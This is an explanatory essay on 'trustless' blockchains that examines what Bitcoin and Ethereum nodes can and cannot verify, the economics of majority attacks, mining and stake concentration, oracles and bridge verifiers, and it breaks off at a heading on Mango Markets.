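# "Trustless" blockchains as a test of replacing trust with verification

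## What does "don't trust, verify" mean, and what does a blockchain check?

A blockchain is a public record of transactions. Many computers each keep a copy and add to it under a shared set of rules, and no bank or company controls a master copy. The first blockchain, Bitcoin, started in January 2009 and records payments in a currency of the same name. Its users adopted the motto "don't trust, verify". Anyone with an ordinary computer can check every payment against the rules, so nobody should have to take the word of whoever runs the system. Later blockchains extended the idea to loans, markets and other financial contracts, and together they amount to a long and expensive test of how far checking can replace trust. Researchers now propose some of the same tools for checking claims about AI systems and the companies that build them, so the results matter outside finance too.

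"Trust" has many meanings, and arguments about blockchains often switch between them. Here it means relying on someone's conduct while exposed to harm if they fail or cheat. Becker and Bodó (2021), in *Trust in blockchain-based systems*, similarly define it as reliance on another party despite a risk, and they complain that many academic works on the subject never define it precisely. A *trustless* system is one whose users supposedly need not trust any particular person or company, though scholars dispute whether any system deserves the word. The more modest aim of *trust minimisation* is to reduce the number of parties who must behave well and the harm each can do, without claiming to reach zero.

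### The double-spending problem

A digital coin is a string of data, so a buyer who sends one to a stranger over the internet can keep a copy and send the same coin to a second seller. This is called double spending. Banknotes don't have this problem, because a buyer who hands one over no longer has it. Before Bitcoin, the usual way to prevent double spending was to have a company keep a central ledger and check each coin against a list of those already spent.

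Relying on a company to keep the ledger works, but it has drawbacks. In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that proposed the system, the pseudonymous Nakamoto argued that a company in the middle cannot avoid settling disputes, so no payment is completely final. Merchants who fear a reversal press customers for more information than they would otherwise need, and the cost of mediation rules out very small payments. Everyone who holds the money also depends on the fate of the company that keeps the ledger.

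### From the cypherpunks to Nakamoto

The wish to do without such companies is older than Bitcoin. In the early 1990s, a loose group of cryptographers and privacy advocates called themselves cypherpunks. Elon University names Eric Hughes, John Gilmore and Tim May as the founders. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, dated 9 March 1993, Hughes told readers not to expect governments or corporations to grant them privacy out of kindness. People who wanted privacy would have to build it with cryptography, digital signatures and electronic money. Hughes wanted private payments and did not discuss whether money keeps its value. He also conceded, as later enthusiasts tended not to, that privacy extends only as far as other people cooperate and so has to be part of a social contract.

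In *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* (2001), the computer scientist Nick Szabo argued that a designer who writes a "trusted third party" into a security protocol leaves a hole that somebody else must fix, usually at great expense. The main example, drawn from Szabo's own work, was the web's early encryption standards, which required each secure site to obtain a certificate from an authority that vouched for the site's identity. Verisign, the most popular authority, charged several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the encryption code cost a user a few dollars at most.

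Szabo also borrowed the idea of replacing "trusts" with "is vulnerable to" from Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others. A protocol with a trusted third party then becomes one whose users are vulnerable to a third party, which makes it sound much less appealing.

Szabo granted that no protocol is fully free of assumptions of trust and concluded that every protocol has holes, so the essay is not a call to abolish trust. Szabo recommended listing the assumptions, estimating what each would cost, and designing around the cheapest. Often the best a designer could do was replace one complicated institution with a few simpler ones plus mathematics, which Szabo counted as a big win. One example in the essay, which Szabo kept revising until 2005, is what people now call *trusted hardware*: a chip that isolates a program and signs a statement, called an *attestation*, of which program it ran. People who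 use a distant server can then confirm that it runs the code they have read without relying on the server's operator, but, as Szabo pointed out, they still have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Money was an obvious candidate for replacing trust with verification. In *Bit Gold*, Szabo complained that the value of money depends on trust in a third party, and cited the inflations of the twentieth century. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, had sketched a scheme called b-money in 1998. *Wei Dai/Satoshi Nakamoto 2009 Bitcoin emails* records that Nakamoto asked Dai for the details of a citation, and that Dai mentioned Szabo in his reply. Nakamoto's published paper cites Dai but not Szabo, so its citations are a poor guide to who influenced whom.

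Nakamoto asked for a payment system "based on cryptographic proof instead of trust". *Security Aspects of Blockchain*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, presents the result as the first digital cash scheme that needed no bank and relied on rough agreement among most of the participating computers, called nodes. The first page of Nakamoto's paper says the system is secure as long as honest nodes together control more computing power than any group of attackers. From the beginning, then, Bitcoin relied both on proofs that anyone could check and on an assumption about how the owners of most of the computing power would behave. Much of the confusion over the word "trustless" comes from failing to distinguish the two.

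On 11 February 2009, Nakamoto (2009) made the case in plainer, more political terms in *Bitcoin open source implementation of P2P currency*, arguing that the root problem with ordinary money is the trust it requires. The public must trust a central bank not to debase the currency, and commercial banks to hold deposits safely, lend prudently and keep customers' affairs private. Nakamoto compared this with the shared computers of a generation earlier, whose users had to trust an administrator to keep their files private until strong encryption removed that need.

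The comparison with encryption is only partly right. Encryption protects a file from anyone without the key, regardless of what others do, but a payment depends on other people agreeing that it came first. Verification also cannot replace some of what a central bank does. When a reader on the P2P Foundation's forum asked who would adjust the supply of coins as the number of users changed, Nakamoto answered that nobody would. The job would have needed a trusted party, since Nakamoto knew of no way for software to learn what things are worth in the real world. So the rules fix the supply in advance, and the price changes instead.

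### One payment, step by step

Take a buyer who has 0.8 of a bitcoin and wants to send a seller 0.5.

The buyer's software holds a private key, which is a very large secret number, and a public key computed from it. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the public key to the private one. The software also constantly uses a *hash function*, which turns data of any size into a short fingerprint. The same data always give the same fingerprint, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), an introduction from the US standards agency NIST, estimates that finding two inputs with the same fingerprint would take about 2^128 attempts with Bitcoin's hash function. At its 2015 speed, the whole Bitcoin network would have needed some 36 trillion years to make that many. To receive money, a seller gives out an address, a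 string that is typically a hash of the seller's public key.

Bitcoin keeps no account balances. *Block Chain*, a chapter of Bitcoin's developer guide, explains that coins move from transaction to transaction. Each payment uses up outputs of earlier payments and creates new ones. The buyer's 0.8 is an unspent output. The new transaction uses it as an input and creates two outputs, 0.5 for the seller and 0.2999 back to the buyer as change. The remaining 0.0001 is a fee for whoever adds the transaction to the record. The software then signs the transaction with the private key. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the signer had the private key and that nobody has altered the transaction since. The textbook *Computer Security and the Internet* therefore describes a coin as a chain of signatures.

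Next the software broadcasts the transaction to some nodes, which check it and pass it on to others. At this point the seller has a valid signature but no assurance that the buyer has not signed the same 0.8 over to someone else. Nakamoto reasoned that one has to know about all transactions to know that no conflicting one exists. So the nodes need to agree on a single ordered list of transactions, through a procedure called *consensus*. In the mailing-list thread around Nakamoto's *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, one early reader objected that with hundreds of millions of users, each computer would need a lot of bandwidth to keep up with all or most of the transactions.

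Specialised nodes called miners order the transactions. A miner collects waiting transactions into a *block*, hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, the *Merkle root*. *Why and how Bitcoin uses Merkle trees* describes a real block in which the rows shrink from 640 hashes to 320, to 160 and eventually to 5, where the leftover hash is paired with itself. Changing any payment in the block would change the root. This tree of hashes also allows very short proofs that a block contains a given payment. For a block of five transactions, three hashes and the block's 80-byte header are enough.

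That header contains the Merkle root, the hash of the previous block's header, and a number called a nonce that the miner can change. The miner must find a header whose hash is below a target set by the rules, a requirement called *proof of work*. The only known method is trial and error, but anyone can check the result by computing one hash. Every 2,016 blocks, the nodes recalculate the target so that a block takes about ten minutes on average. The search uses a lot of electricity, and that expense makes the record hard to rewrite. Because each header includes the hash of the one before, someone who alters an old payment has to redo the work for that block and every later block, and then overtake the miners who have kept extending the original chain. When two versions of the chain compete, nodes follow the valid one with the most total work.

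How long should the seller wait before shipping the goods? Nakamoto treated this as a race between honest miners and a buyer who is secretly preparing a chain in which the payment goes back to the buyer. Let p be the probability that honest miners find the next block and q = 1 − p the probability that the attacker does. An attacker who is z blocks behind will catch up eventually with probability (q/p)^z if q is smaller than p, and with certainty otherwise. The seller cannot see how far the secret chain has already got, so Nakamoto modelled its progress as a Poisson variable with mean λ = zq/p and averaged over the possibilities. The attacker's chance of success, once z blocks have followed the payment, is

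P = 1 − Σ (k = 0 to z) [λ^k e^(−λ) / k!] × [1 − (q/p)^(z−k)]

An attacker with a tenth of the network's computing power has about a 0.02 per cent chance of reversing a payment after six blocks, which take roughly an hour. If the attacker has 30 per cent, the seller has to wait 24 blocks to push the risk below 0.1 per cent. At 45 per cent, the wait is 340 blocks, or more than two days, and at half or more, no wait is long enough.

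Last, the block reaches the *full nodes*, computers that download every block and check it against all the rules. Bitcoin Wiki's *Protocol rules* lists the checks in the order the software makes them. The header's hash must meet the target, and the Merkle root must match the transactions. Each input must refer to an output that exists and that no earlier transaction has spent. Each signature must be valid, and no transaction may pay out more than it takes in. The miner may claim at most the fees in the block plus a fixed number of new coins. If any check fails, the nodes reject the whole block, however much work went into it. Saylor Academy's *Validating Blocks* explains that miners don't award themselves a thousand coins because every node would reject the block, and the miner would have wasted the electricity used to make it.

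### Stakes, contracts and proofs

Ethereum, a later blockchain and the main one for running programs, chooses who adds the next block by *proof of stake*. Validators lock up a deposit, which eth2book.info's *Part 2* puts at 32 ether, the network's currency. The deposit entitles them to propose blocks and vote on them, and they can lose some or all of it for cheating. Once validators with about two-thirds of all the staked ether have agreed on a stretch of the chain, it counts as final. Reversing it would mean destroying a large amount of ether, according to *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a page of Ethereum's documentation. Like proof of work, proof of stake protects the chain by making misconduct expensive, so an attacker who is rich enough or doesn't mind losing money could still succeed in principle.

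A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves assets by its own rules. Every full node runs the same program on the same inputs and should get the same result. This lets the nodes check that the program ran as written, but not that it does what its users expected.

A *multisignature* requires a set number of key holders, say three out of five, to sign before assets move or code changes. It guards against one stolen key or one corrupt insider. A node can count the signatures, but it cannot determine whether the five keys belong to five independent people or to one person.

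The Merkle root is an example of a *commitment*, a short fingerprint of a larger body of data that makes any later change to the data detectable. If a company publishes the fingerprint of its accounts today, anyone who sees the accounts next year can check that they are the same ones. The check does not show whether the accounts were accurate in the first place, because a company can also commit to false figures.

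A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party prove to another that it carried out a stated computation correctly, without revealing anything else about the private inputs. For instance, a payer could prove that the inputs of a payment cover its outputs without disclosing any of the amounts. In many designs, checking the proof also takes far less work than repeating the computation. The guarantee covers only the stated computation, so if the statement omits an important condition, a valid proof does not show that the condition was met.

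### What a full node can establish, and what it cannot

*Bitcoin Core Validation*, a page promoting Bitcoin's most widely used node software, compares the owner of a full node to a scientist who repeats an experiment and so need not trust the colleagues who first reported it. The comparison holds up well for some kinds of facts. A full node can establish that whoever spent each coin had the right key, that nobody has spent the same coin twice within the chain, and that miners have issued exactly as many coins as the schedule allows. The schedule began at 50 coins a block and halves every 210,000 blocks, so the total approaches 21 million around 2140. Miners had produced roughly 976,000 blocks by mid-November 2026, which by the same formula gives a reward of 3.125 coins a block and about 20.1 million coins in existence, a figure people can know without trusting a central bank's announcement.

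These guarantees hold even if an attacker controls most of the computing power. Nakamoto noted that the attacker still could not create coins from nothing or take coins that had never been his, because honest nodes would reject the blocks. The attacker could take back payments he had recently made, which would harm the seller in the example, but a dishonest bank could do considerably more damage.

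D-Central, a company in the business, acknowledges in its glossary entry *full node* that "don't trust, verify" is literally true only for people who run their own node. A lighter method, already described in Nakamoto's paper, is to download only the block headers and ask full nodes for a Merkle proof that a given payment is in a block. By Learn Bitcoin's count, the headers came to about 78 megabytes as of November 2026, compared with at least 911 gigabytes for a full node. A wallet that uses this method can check that miners put work into a block containing the payment, but it relies on the miners to ensure that the payment and the block obey the rules. Many wallets check even less and ask a *hosted node*, a company's server that reports on the state of the blockchain.

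By default, a new full node skips some checks when it first downloads the chain. *assumevalid* (l0rinc, 2025), a note by a contributor to the Bitcoin Core software, describes a setting that skips checking the scripts, including the signatures, in one specified block and all the blocks before it. The developers write that block's identity into the software. Spark's *assume valid*, another commercial glossary, says this roughly halves the download time without meaningfully reducing security, because the node still checks the proof of work, the supply rules and the set of unspent coins. That seems mostly fair, since anyone can turn the setting off and check every signature back to 2009, and a false entry would be visible in the public code. Still, a new user who keeps the default relies on the developers and reviewers to have checked the old signatures.

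Some facts can't be verified from inside the chain. A signature shows access to a private key, as Yaga and colleagues stress, but not who used it. A thief who copies a key can produce signatures as valid as the owner's. So can a company with *custody* of someone else's coins, which means it holds the secret keys that control them.

A node also cannot check whether a reported price is true. Smart contracts that need prices get them from an *oracle*, a service that reports facts from outside a blockchain to the programs on it, and the nodes can confirm only that the oracle sent a certain number. Other blockchains count as outside too. A *bridge* releases assets on one chain after receiving a report that matching assets were locked or destroyed on another, and some person or system has to supply that report. With a *stablecoin*, a token meant to hold the value of a currency, the chain shows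 who has the tokens but not whether the company that issued them has the dollars to back them.

A node also doesn't check whether its rules are good, or whether everybody else uses the same ones. In 2026 some operators installed versions of Bitcoin Knots, a variant of the usual software, that enforce a proposal called BIP-110 to limit the data people can attach to transactions. Learn Bitcoin's *Full Node* records that on 8 August those nodes began to reject blocks that the rest of the network accepted, and left the main chain. Computers on both sides were verifying blocks, but they used different definitions of "valid", and people had to choose between those definitions. A *hard fork* is a rule change that old software rejects, so it forces every user to make that choice by deciding which version to run.

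### Three questions for the later cases

A claim that a system was trustless, or that a trustless system failed, is therefore hard to assess without knowing what people verified, what they took on trust, and which of the two failed.

In July 2015, according to *Bitcoin Core Validation*, several large miners accidentally produced a chain that broke the rules and ran several blocks longer than the valid one. They probably had more than half of the network's computing power. Full nodes with recent software checked the blocks and rejected them. Many header-only wallets, and some companies that held coins for customers, accepted the invalid chain because they trusted that the longest chain was valid. The miners eventually abandoned it and lost more than $37,500 of income. The page attributes their decision to a wish to stay compatible with people running Bitcoin Core, which is plausible, though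 it is also a convenient explanation for the software's promoters. The checks worked where people ran them, and the failure came from trusting miners to produce valid blocks.

Stolen keys are harder to classify because the check works as designed and still lets a theft through. The thief's signature is valid, so the nodes accept it and the owner loses the money. The check tests only whether the signer has the key. The failure was in the assumption that nobody except the owner had it.

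## What keeps the ledger honest, and what does that cost?

Signatures protect coins from theft, but someone with most of Bitcoin's computing power can still rewrite recent blocks and take back a payment they made. A full node will accept the replacement blocks because they obey all the rules and contain more work than the originals. The seller's only protection is that the attack should cost more than it brings in.

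Suppose the victim is an exchange, a company that swaps coins for dollars or other assets. The attacker deposits coins, sells them, and waits for the exchange to pay out, while secretly mining a longer chain that leaves out the deposit. The attacker then publishes that chain and ends up with both the coins and the proceeds. A small purchase wouldn't justify the effort, so a sensible attacker would make many large payments at once and reverse them all.

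### Budish's three equations

Nakamoto assumed an honest majority. In *Trust at Scale* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025), the economist Budish asked what it would take to make buying a majority unprofitable. Budish thinks Nakamoto was wrong to borrow the idea of a safe threshold from earlier research on networks of known computers. A company that runs its own servers can sensibly ask how many might fail at once. In a system that anyone can join anonymously, the designer also has to ask what an attacker would pay to cross the threshold and what they would gain.

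Suppose the network has N units of computing power, and running one unit for the length of one block costs c, including electricity and the rental cost of the machine. Each block pays a reward of p. If p is greater than N × c, mining is profitable and more machines join. If it is smaller, some miners switch off. Competition therefore pushes the total cost of mining a block towards the reward:

N × c = p

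Miners seem to behave roughly like this. ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reports that the network's computing power fell about 12 per cent between late 2025 and late July 2026, as mining became less profitable and companies moved their electricity to AI data centres. Computing power had recovered by the week ending 22 October, according to NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Hashrate Reclaims One Zettahash As Mining Competition Rebounds* (2026).

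An outside attacker must run more computing power than all the honest miners together for as long as the attack lasts. Let t be the cost of the attack, measured in blocks of normal mining. An attacker who runs 1.5 times the honest miners' power for ten blocks has a t of 15. If V is the attacker's gain, the attack doesn't pay as long as

t × N × c > V

Since N × c equals p, this becomes

p > V / t

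If an attack is worth $1 billion and costs as much as mining 100 blocks, the reward must exceed $10 million a block to deter it. At ten minutes a block, there are 52,560 blocks in a year, so the rewards total about $526 billion a year. Users pay this through fees and through new coins that dilute the old ones, whether or not anyone attacks.

Bitcoin pays miners far less than that. Basis Desk's *Mining Pool Centralization* (2026) gives a price of $60,845 on 26 November 2026. At that price, the 3.125 new coins in each block were worth about $190,000, which adds up to about $10 billion a year. Without fees, a block reward of that size deters attacks worth up to $19 million if t is 100. Each halving of the new coins reduces this protection unless the price or the fees rise to compensate.

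The right value of t depends mainly on how long sellers wait before they hand over the goods. In the July 2024 manuscript of the article, Budish calculated the cheapest attack for several periods. Each period covers the time the attacker spends making payments and the seller's wait afterward. The table applies the results to an attack worth $1 billion.

| Payments plus wait | Cost of cheapest attack, in blocks of mining | Reward needed per block | Cost per year |
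|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11.7 | $85 million | $4.5 trillion |
| 2 hours | 20 | $50 million | $2.6 trillion |
| 6 hours | 50 | $20 million | $1.0 trillion |
| 1 day | 174 | $5.7 million | $301 billion |
| 1 week | 1,099 | $0.9 million | $48 billion |

Budish's main case covers two hours, one of payments and one for Bitcoin's customary wait. The cheapest attack then uses about 59 per cent of all the computing power. An attacker with 51 per cent would also succeed eventually, but would take so long to overtake the honest chain that the attack would cost more. On the same assumptions, deterring a $40 billion attack would cost as much as the whole world produces in a year. Waiting a week makes security far cheaper, though few merchants would want to wait that long.

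The attacker may even recover the money spent on the attack, because whoever mines the replacement chain collects its block rewards. Those rewards cover the entire cost if the attacker's machines are as efficient as everyone else's, the mining difficulty stays the same, and the price of the coin doesn't fall. Budish concedes that it is unrealistic to expect all three conditions to hold.

I would put more weight on how the cost grows.

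The required reward rises in proportion to V, so protecting against an attack worth a thousand times as much costs a thousand times as much. Other kinds of security are cheaper to scale. Making a cryptographic key slightly longer takes almost no effort and makes it vastly harder to guess. A bank needs only a few guards, because the police can come to any bank in the city and robbers expect to go to prison. Budish puts the cost of this kind of trust in American finance at no more than 0.1 per cent of the amounts transacted. Bitcoin's users in effect have to pay for enough computing power to outmatch any attacker, every ten minutes for as long as the system runs.

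### Why has nobody attacked Bitcoin?

*The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (Budish, 2018), an earlier version of the argument, suggested that Bitcoin would suffer a majority attack if it became important enough, for instance as a store of value like gold. Bitcoin has since come fairly close to that, with all the coins together worth about $1.2 trillion at the November 2026 price. Yet Budish's 2024 manuscript records no majority attack on Bitcoin or Ethereum, so the simple model must leave something out.

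Budish's own explanation is specialised equipment. Since 2013, most miners have used chips that are useful only for computing Bitcoin's hash function. If an attack destroys confidence in the coin, these chips lose their value too, so the attacker loses the price of the machines as well as a few hours of running costs. If C is the price of one unit of equipment, deterrence then requires roughly N × C > V.

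To estimate N × C, Budish assumes that equipment makes up 40 per cent of mining costs and that its annual cost, including depreciation and risk, is half its price. A reward of $250,000 a block then implies about $12.5 billion of equipment, close to what the machines would have cost at 2023 retail prices. At the November 2026 reward, the same formula gives about $9.5 billion. Each dollar of reward deters an attack about 2,500 times larger than in the two-hour case in the table.

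This deterrent works only if an attack would ruin the coin, which would also ruin the people who hold it. Some attackers might want that outcome, such as a hostile government or a trader who had bet on a fall in the price. Futures allow such bets, and in April 2024 outstanding Bitcoin futures came to about $9 billion on the Chicago exchange CME and about $24 billion on the main crypto exchanges. Prosecution would be another way to punish attackers, but then the security would come partly from the courts, which Bitcoin was supposed to do without.

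Attacks on smaller coins fit the equipment explanation. Budish lists eight majority attacks between 2018 and 2021 on three coins that had split off from Bitcoin or Ethereum. The largest known theft was $18.6 million from Bitcoin Gold in May 2018, when all its coins were worth about $1 billion. Ethereum Classic suffered three attacks in August 2020, and the longest replaced 7,000 blocks, about a day's worth. Miners could use the same machines on other coins, so an attacker could wreck one of these coins without making the equipment worthless. Nodes accepted the replacement chains because they were valid, so checking them did not protect the coins once a dishonest miner controlled most of the computing power.

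### Replies from the defenders

The cost of mining grows with the value at stake, regardless of what conventional finance charges. Some economists and practitioners rightly point out that conventional finance is expensive today too, because banks and card companies have market power.

Supporters of Bitcoin often say that the community would respond to an attack with a hard fork, agreeing to ignore the attacker's chain and perhaps changing the hash function to make the attacker's machines useless. Budish accepts that this could make an attack harder. But changing the hash function would also make honest miners' machines useless, leaving the coin without specialised equipment to deter the next attack. And a bank that had lost billions would depend on a loosely organised group of enthusiasts deciding to take its side.

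Daniel Moroz and colleagues proposed that the victim of a majority attack could assemble its own majority of computing power and extend the original chain. Budish considers the game theory valid, but this defense would require every large user to be ready to mount a majority attack at short notice.

A more promising reply is to spread the cost over more payments. In Budish's main case, protecting against a $1 billion attack costs $25,000 per payment with 2,000 payments in a block. With a thousand times as many payments, the cost falls to $25 each, unless the extra activity also gives an attacker more to steal. Users could also settle small payments elsewhere and put only occasional large ones on the blockchain, with a long wait. Most everyday payments would then depend on other forms of trust.

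Defenders of proof of stake accept much of the criticism. In 2016 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, made an informal version of the argument as a reason to abandon proof of work, objecting that the network had to spend as much every day as the attackers it was meant to deter.

Under proof of stake, the software can punish an attacker directly. A block becomes final only when validators holding two-thirds of the stake sign it. If two conflicting blocks both become final, validators holding at least one-third of the stake must have signed both, and their signatures prove it. The software can then destroy those validators' deposits, a penalty called *slashing*, and leave honest validators' deposits alone. The attacker loses capital even if the currency keeps its value.

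Budish regards this as a real improvement, with limits. An attacker with at least two-thirds of the stake can withdraw the guilty deposits before the punishment takes effect. Against smaller attackers, slashing works reliably only if network delays have a known maximum. Validators with more than a third of the stake can also stop blocks from becoming final by going silent, which looks the same as an ordinary outage. The software penalises silence slowly, and Budish calculates that a one-day halt would cost 0.09 per cent of the honest stake and a week 4.68 per cent. According to Ethereum's own documentation, the only real defences against a two-thirds attacker are the enormous cost of the attack and an agreement among users to adopt a different chain.

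### Bitcoin's first miners

In Bitcoin's first two years, honest miners were few and large, unlike the many small ones in Budish's model. Blackburn, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation among an anonymous group protected Bitcoin during failures of decentralization*, worked out who mined the coins between the launch in January 2009 and 9 February 2011, when the price reached one dollar.

Miners used many addresses, so the researchers had to work out which ones had the same owner. They exploited patterns that the early mining software left in apparently random data, and miners' careless habits, such as paying from several addresses at once. They tested the method against forum posts that identified the owners of addresses. The method correctly linked 2,978 of 2,982 pairs with the same owner and separated 13,221 of 13,308 pairs with different owners.

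Just 64 people or groups had mined most of the coins. The paper contrasts this with an earlier estimate of 75,000 participants, which isn't quite fair because that estimate counts everybody, not just the main miners. The evidence on who controlled the network is more informative. Nakamoto often had most of the computing power during the first eleven months. Three other miners each produced at least six blocks in a row, and one of them could have attacked the network during five six-hour periods in early October 2010. Judging by how often miners other than Nakamoto had such streaks, the network was about as decentralised as one with five equal miners.

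The researchers found no evidence that anyone took these chances. To explore why, they had 832 volunteers play a game in groups of eight. A prize grew each round, and each player in turn could pass or end the game by taking a larger payoff. Perfectly rational, selfish players would take the payoff in the first round. Only 8.7 per cent did so, compared with 16.7 per cent in a two-player version with the same payoffs.

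Blackburn and colleagues conclude that Bitcoin's early success rested on a small group of altruists. The data are strong evidence that these miners could have attacked, but weaker evidence about their motives. Until somebody bought two pizzas for 10,000 coins in May 2010, there was hardly anything to gain by spending a coin twice. The biggest miners also owned a lot of coins that an attack might have made worthless. The researchers acknowledge that other factors may have contributed. Their small-stakes online game also can't show how people would behave with a billion dollars at stake. Whatever the miners' motives, early users depended on the conduct of a few people, most of whom they couldn't identify.

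### Pools and large validators

Mining has far more money behind it now, but control over it is still concentrated. DSHR's Blog (2022) attributes this to economies of scale, which give bigger participants higher profit margins, so that a few of them, or perhaps just one, come to dominate. Smaller miners join *pools*, which combine their computing power and share the rewards, to get a steady income instead of rare large payouts.

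The US defence research agency DARPA commissioned the security company Trail of Bits to study the problem (DARPA 2022). The resulting report, *Are Blockchains Decentralized?* (Sultanik, Remie and colleagues 2022), counted how few parties could disrupt each blockchain. Four could disrupt Bitcoin, because the four largest mining pools had more than 51 per cent of the computing power. For Ethereum, which still used proof of work, the number was two in January 2021 and three in April 2022. The report also found that 60 per cent of Bitcoin's traffic passed through three internet providers. Delays in that traffic help an attacker, because honest miners waste work on outdated blocks. In the first half of 2021, such delays lowered the share of computing power needed for a majority attack to about 49 per cent.

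On most proof-of-stake chains, parties that together hold a third of the stake can halt the network. In August 2021, that took 25 parties on Avalanche, 19 on Solana and two on Polygon. Ethereum's proof-of-stake chain, which already ran alongside its main one, had as many as 219,182 validators, but four depositors held more than a third of the stake.

In November 2026, according to Basis Desk, a few pools, including Foundry USA, AntPool and F2Pool, together still often had more than half of Bitcoin's computing power. The exchange Binance closed its pool on 10 November, but this can't have made much difference, because the pool was down to 8.2 exahashes (billion billion hashes) per second, less than 1 per cent of the network's total in October. Brooks (2026), in *Binance Pool Exit Sharpens Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns*, worried that the closure would concentrate mining further.

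A pool's operator usually doesn't own most of the machines, and miners who suspect an attack can leave. But they might not notice in time, since the attack in Budish's main case takes about 14 blocks, or less than two and a half hours. Separate ownership also weakens the protection that specialised equipment provides, because if an attack made the machines worthless, much of the loss would fall on the pool's members and not on the operator who ordered it. Operators that are established companies still risk losing their business and being prosecuted, and the same risks discourage fraud at a bank.

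A long list of miners or validators may overstate how many independent parties there are. Zhang and Bojja Venkatakrishnan (2026) argue in *Rethinking Collaborative Trust for Verifiably Decentralized Blockchain Systems* that it is practically impossible to verify whether a group of nodes is colluding, even on an open network with thousands of nodes around the world. Outsiders can sometimes at least spot common ownership. On Binance's own blockchain in August 2021, it took seven validators to reach a third of the stake, but Sultanik and colleagues noted that Binance controlled three of them, so five parties were enough.

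## How does a blockchain learn facts about the outside world?

A cheese-maker in northern Italy discovered that other firms were counterfeiting its products. In a project that began in 2018, it recorded its production on a blockchain and put a code on the product that customers could scan to look up where the cheese came from. Every node can check who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the record is true or describes the cheese in the customer's hand. A counterfeiter can also copy a printed code.

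*Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for Blockchain-Based Business Applications* (Caldarelli, 2022) uses the company to illustrate the *oracle problem*, named after the services that bring outside facts onto a blockchain. An oracle's report goes through the same consensus as any other transaction, but the nodes don't check what it says about the world. Caldarelli describes oracles as bypassing consensus, which isn't strictly accurate, but is still right that an application that needs outside facts isn't trustless, and that relying on one central oracle loses most of the benefits of a decentralised chain.

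An oracle can fail because it accurately passes on data that were wrong at the source, or because somebody corrupts good data on the way. To guard against bad data, the cheese-maker recorded only products whose origin an official certifier had confirmed. The company has no control over the certifier, which has a long-standing reputation to protect. An outside consultant uploaded the data and checked them a second time. These precautions are sensible, but they mean customers rely on a certifier and a consultant as well as on the company. Caldarelli wants designers to publish a "trust model" that explains how they validate and transmit data, why nobody involved would gain by cheating, and when the system might fail. Two decades earlier, Szabo had similarly advised listing a protocol's assumptions.

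### Medians and deposits

A contract can protect itself against a dishonest reporter by collecting several reports and using the median, the middle value when they are in order. Suppose three honest companies report prices of $99, $100 and $101, and two dishonest ones report $1,000. The average is $460, but the median is $101. If three of the five companies were dishonest and reported $1,000, the median would be $1,000. So more than half of the reporters must be honest. They also need separate sources, because five companies that copy their prices from the same exchange will all repeat its mistakes.

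Another remedy is to make reporters put up a deposit. Other people then have a fixed time to object, usually by putting up a deposit of their own, and whoever turns out to be wrong loses the money. Let G be the gain from a false report, D the deposit, and q the chance that somebody exposes the lie in time. If an exposed liar gains nothing, lying pays on average when

(1 − q) × G > q × D

If someone reporting a price deposits $10,000 and could gain $1 million by lying, objectors have to catch the lie about 99 per cent of the time to make it unprofitable. With a deposit of $1 million, catching it half the time is enough, but few honest people would tie up that much money to report a price.

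In principle, this method needs only one honest watcher. That person has to know the right answer, have enough money for the deposit, and get the objection onto the chain before the deadline. Somebody also has to decide which side was right, because the contract can't access facts outside the blockchain.

### What does it cost to buy a vote?

Some oracles settle such disputes by a vote among the holders of a token, with one vote per token. Voters on the winning side earn a reward, and those on the losing side pay a penalty. The designers hope that voters who can't easily coordinate will choose the truth because each expects the others to choose it as the most obvious answer. The method works only if the holders of most of the voting tokens are honest, or at least expect the others to be.

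Suppose holders usually vote with 20 million tokens, each worth $1. An attacker who buys tokens from people who don't vote needs slightly more than 20 million of them to outvote everybody else. If the sellers would otherwise have voted honestly, slightly more than 10 million are enough, since each purchase also removes an honest vote. The attacker can sell the tokens afterwards, so the net cost depends on how far the price falls once people learn of the attack.

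| Fall in the token's price | Loss on 10 million tokens | Loss on 20 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $1 million | $2 million |
| 50 per cent | $5 million | $10 million |
| 100 per cent | $10 million | $20 million |

The attack is profitable if a false answer would earn more than the attacker loses. A $50 million gain would make it worthwhile even if the token became worthless. As with Budish's condition for mining, the amount at stake can grow without the attack becoming more expensive. Designers can require a larger majority, such as 65 per cent of the vote. An attacker who buys from non-voters would then need about 37 million tokens instead of 20 million, but anyone with slightly more than 35 per cent of the vote could block a true answer.

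These figures leave out cheaper attacks. Somebody who already owns a lot of tokens can bet on a question and then vote on it. An attacker can also bribe voters. A holder with $1,000 of tokens may lose $500 if a false result ruins the oracle's reputation, but one small vote will rarely change the result, so that holder might accept $20 to vote dishonestly. If enough others do the same, the bribes cost far less than buying the tokens would have. Penalising voters on the losing side helps only while voters expect the true answer to win.

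### Several verifiers for a bridge

For a bridge, the outside fact is an event on another blockchain. This should be easier to establish than an election result, because the other chain contains signatures and block headers that a program can check. Some bridges use a contract to check a proof of the event. Many others accept signed statements from verifiers, services that watch one chain and report to another.

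LayerZero, a company whose software carries messages between blockchains, lets the developers of each application choose their verifiers (LayerZero, 2026). Developers can name several required verifiers, which must all sign the same message. They can also add optional verifiers and set how many of those must agree. If an application requires two verifiers, a thief has to deceive or corrupt both to forge a message.

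But any required verifier can also stop honest transfers by going offline or refusing to sign. If each is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, and at different times, a bridge that requires three will be unavailable about 3 per cent of the time. A bridge that accepts any three signatures out of five still works when two verifiers are missing, though any three dishonest verifiers can steal its funds.

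The security gained by using several verifiers depends largely on whether they are independent. If a thief has a 1 per cent chance of deceiving each of three independent verifiers, the chance of deceiving all three is one in a million. If all three get their data from the same company's servers, that chance is still close to 1 per cent. Outsiders trying to confirm how a company trained an AI model also need an independent witness.

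### Mango Markets: an accurate report of a manipulated price

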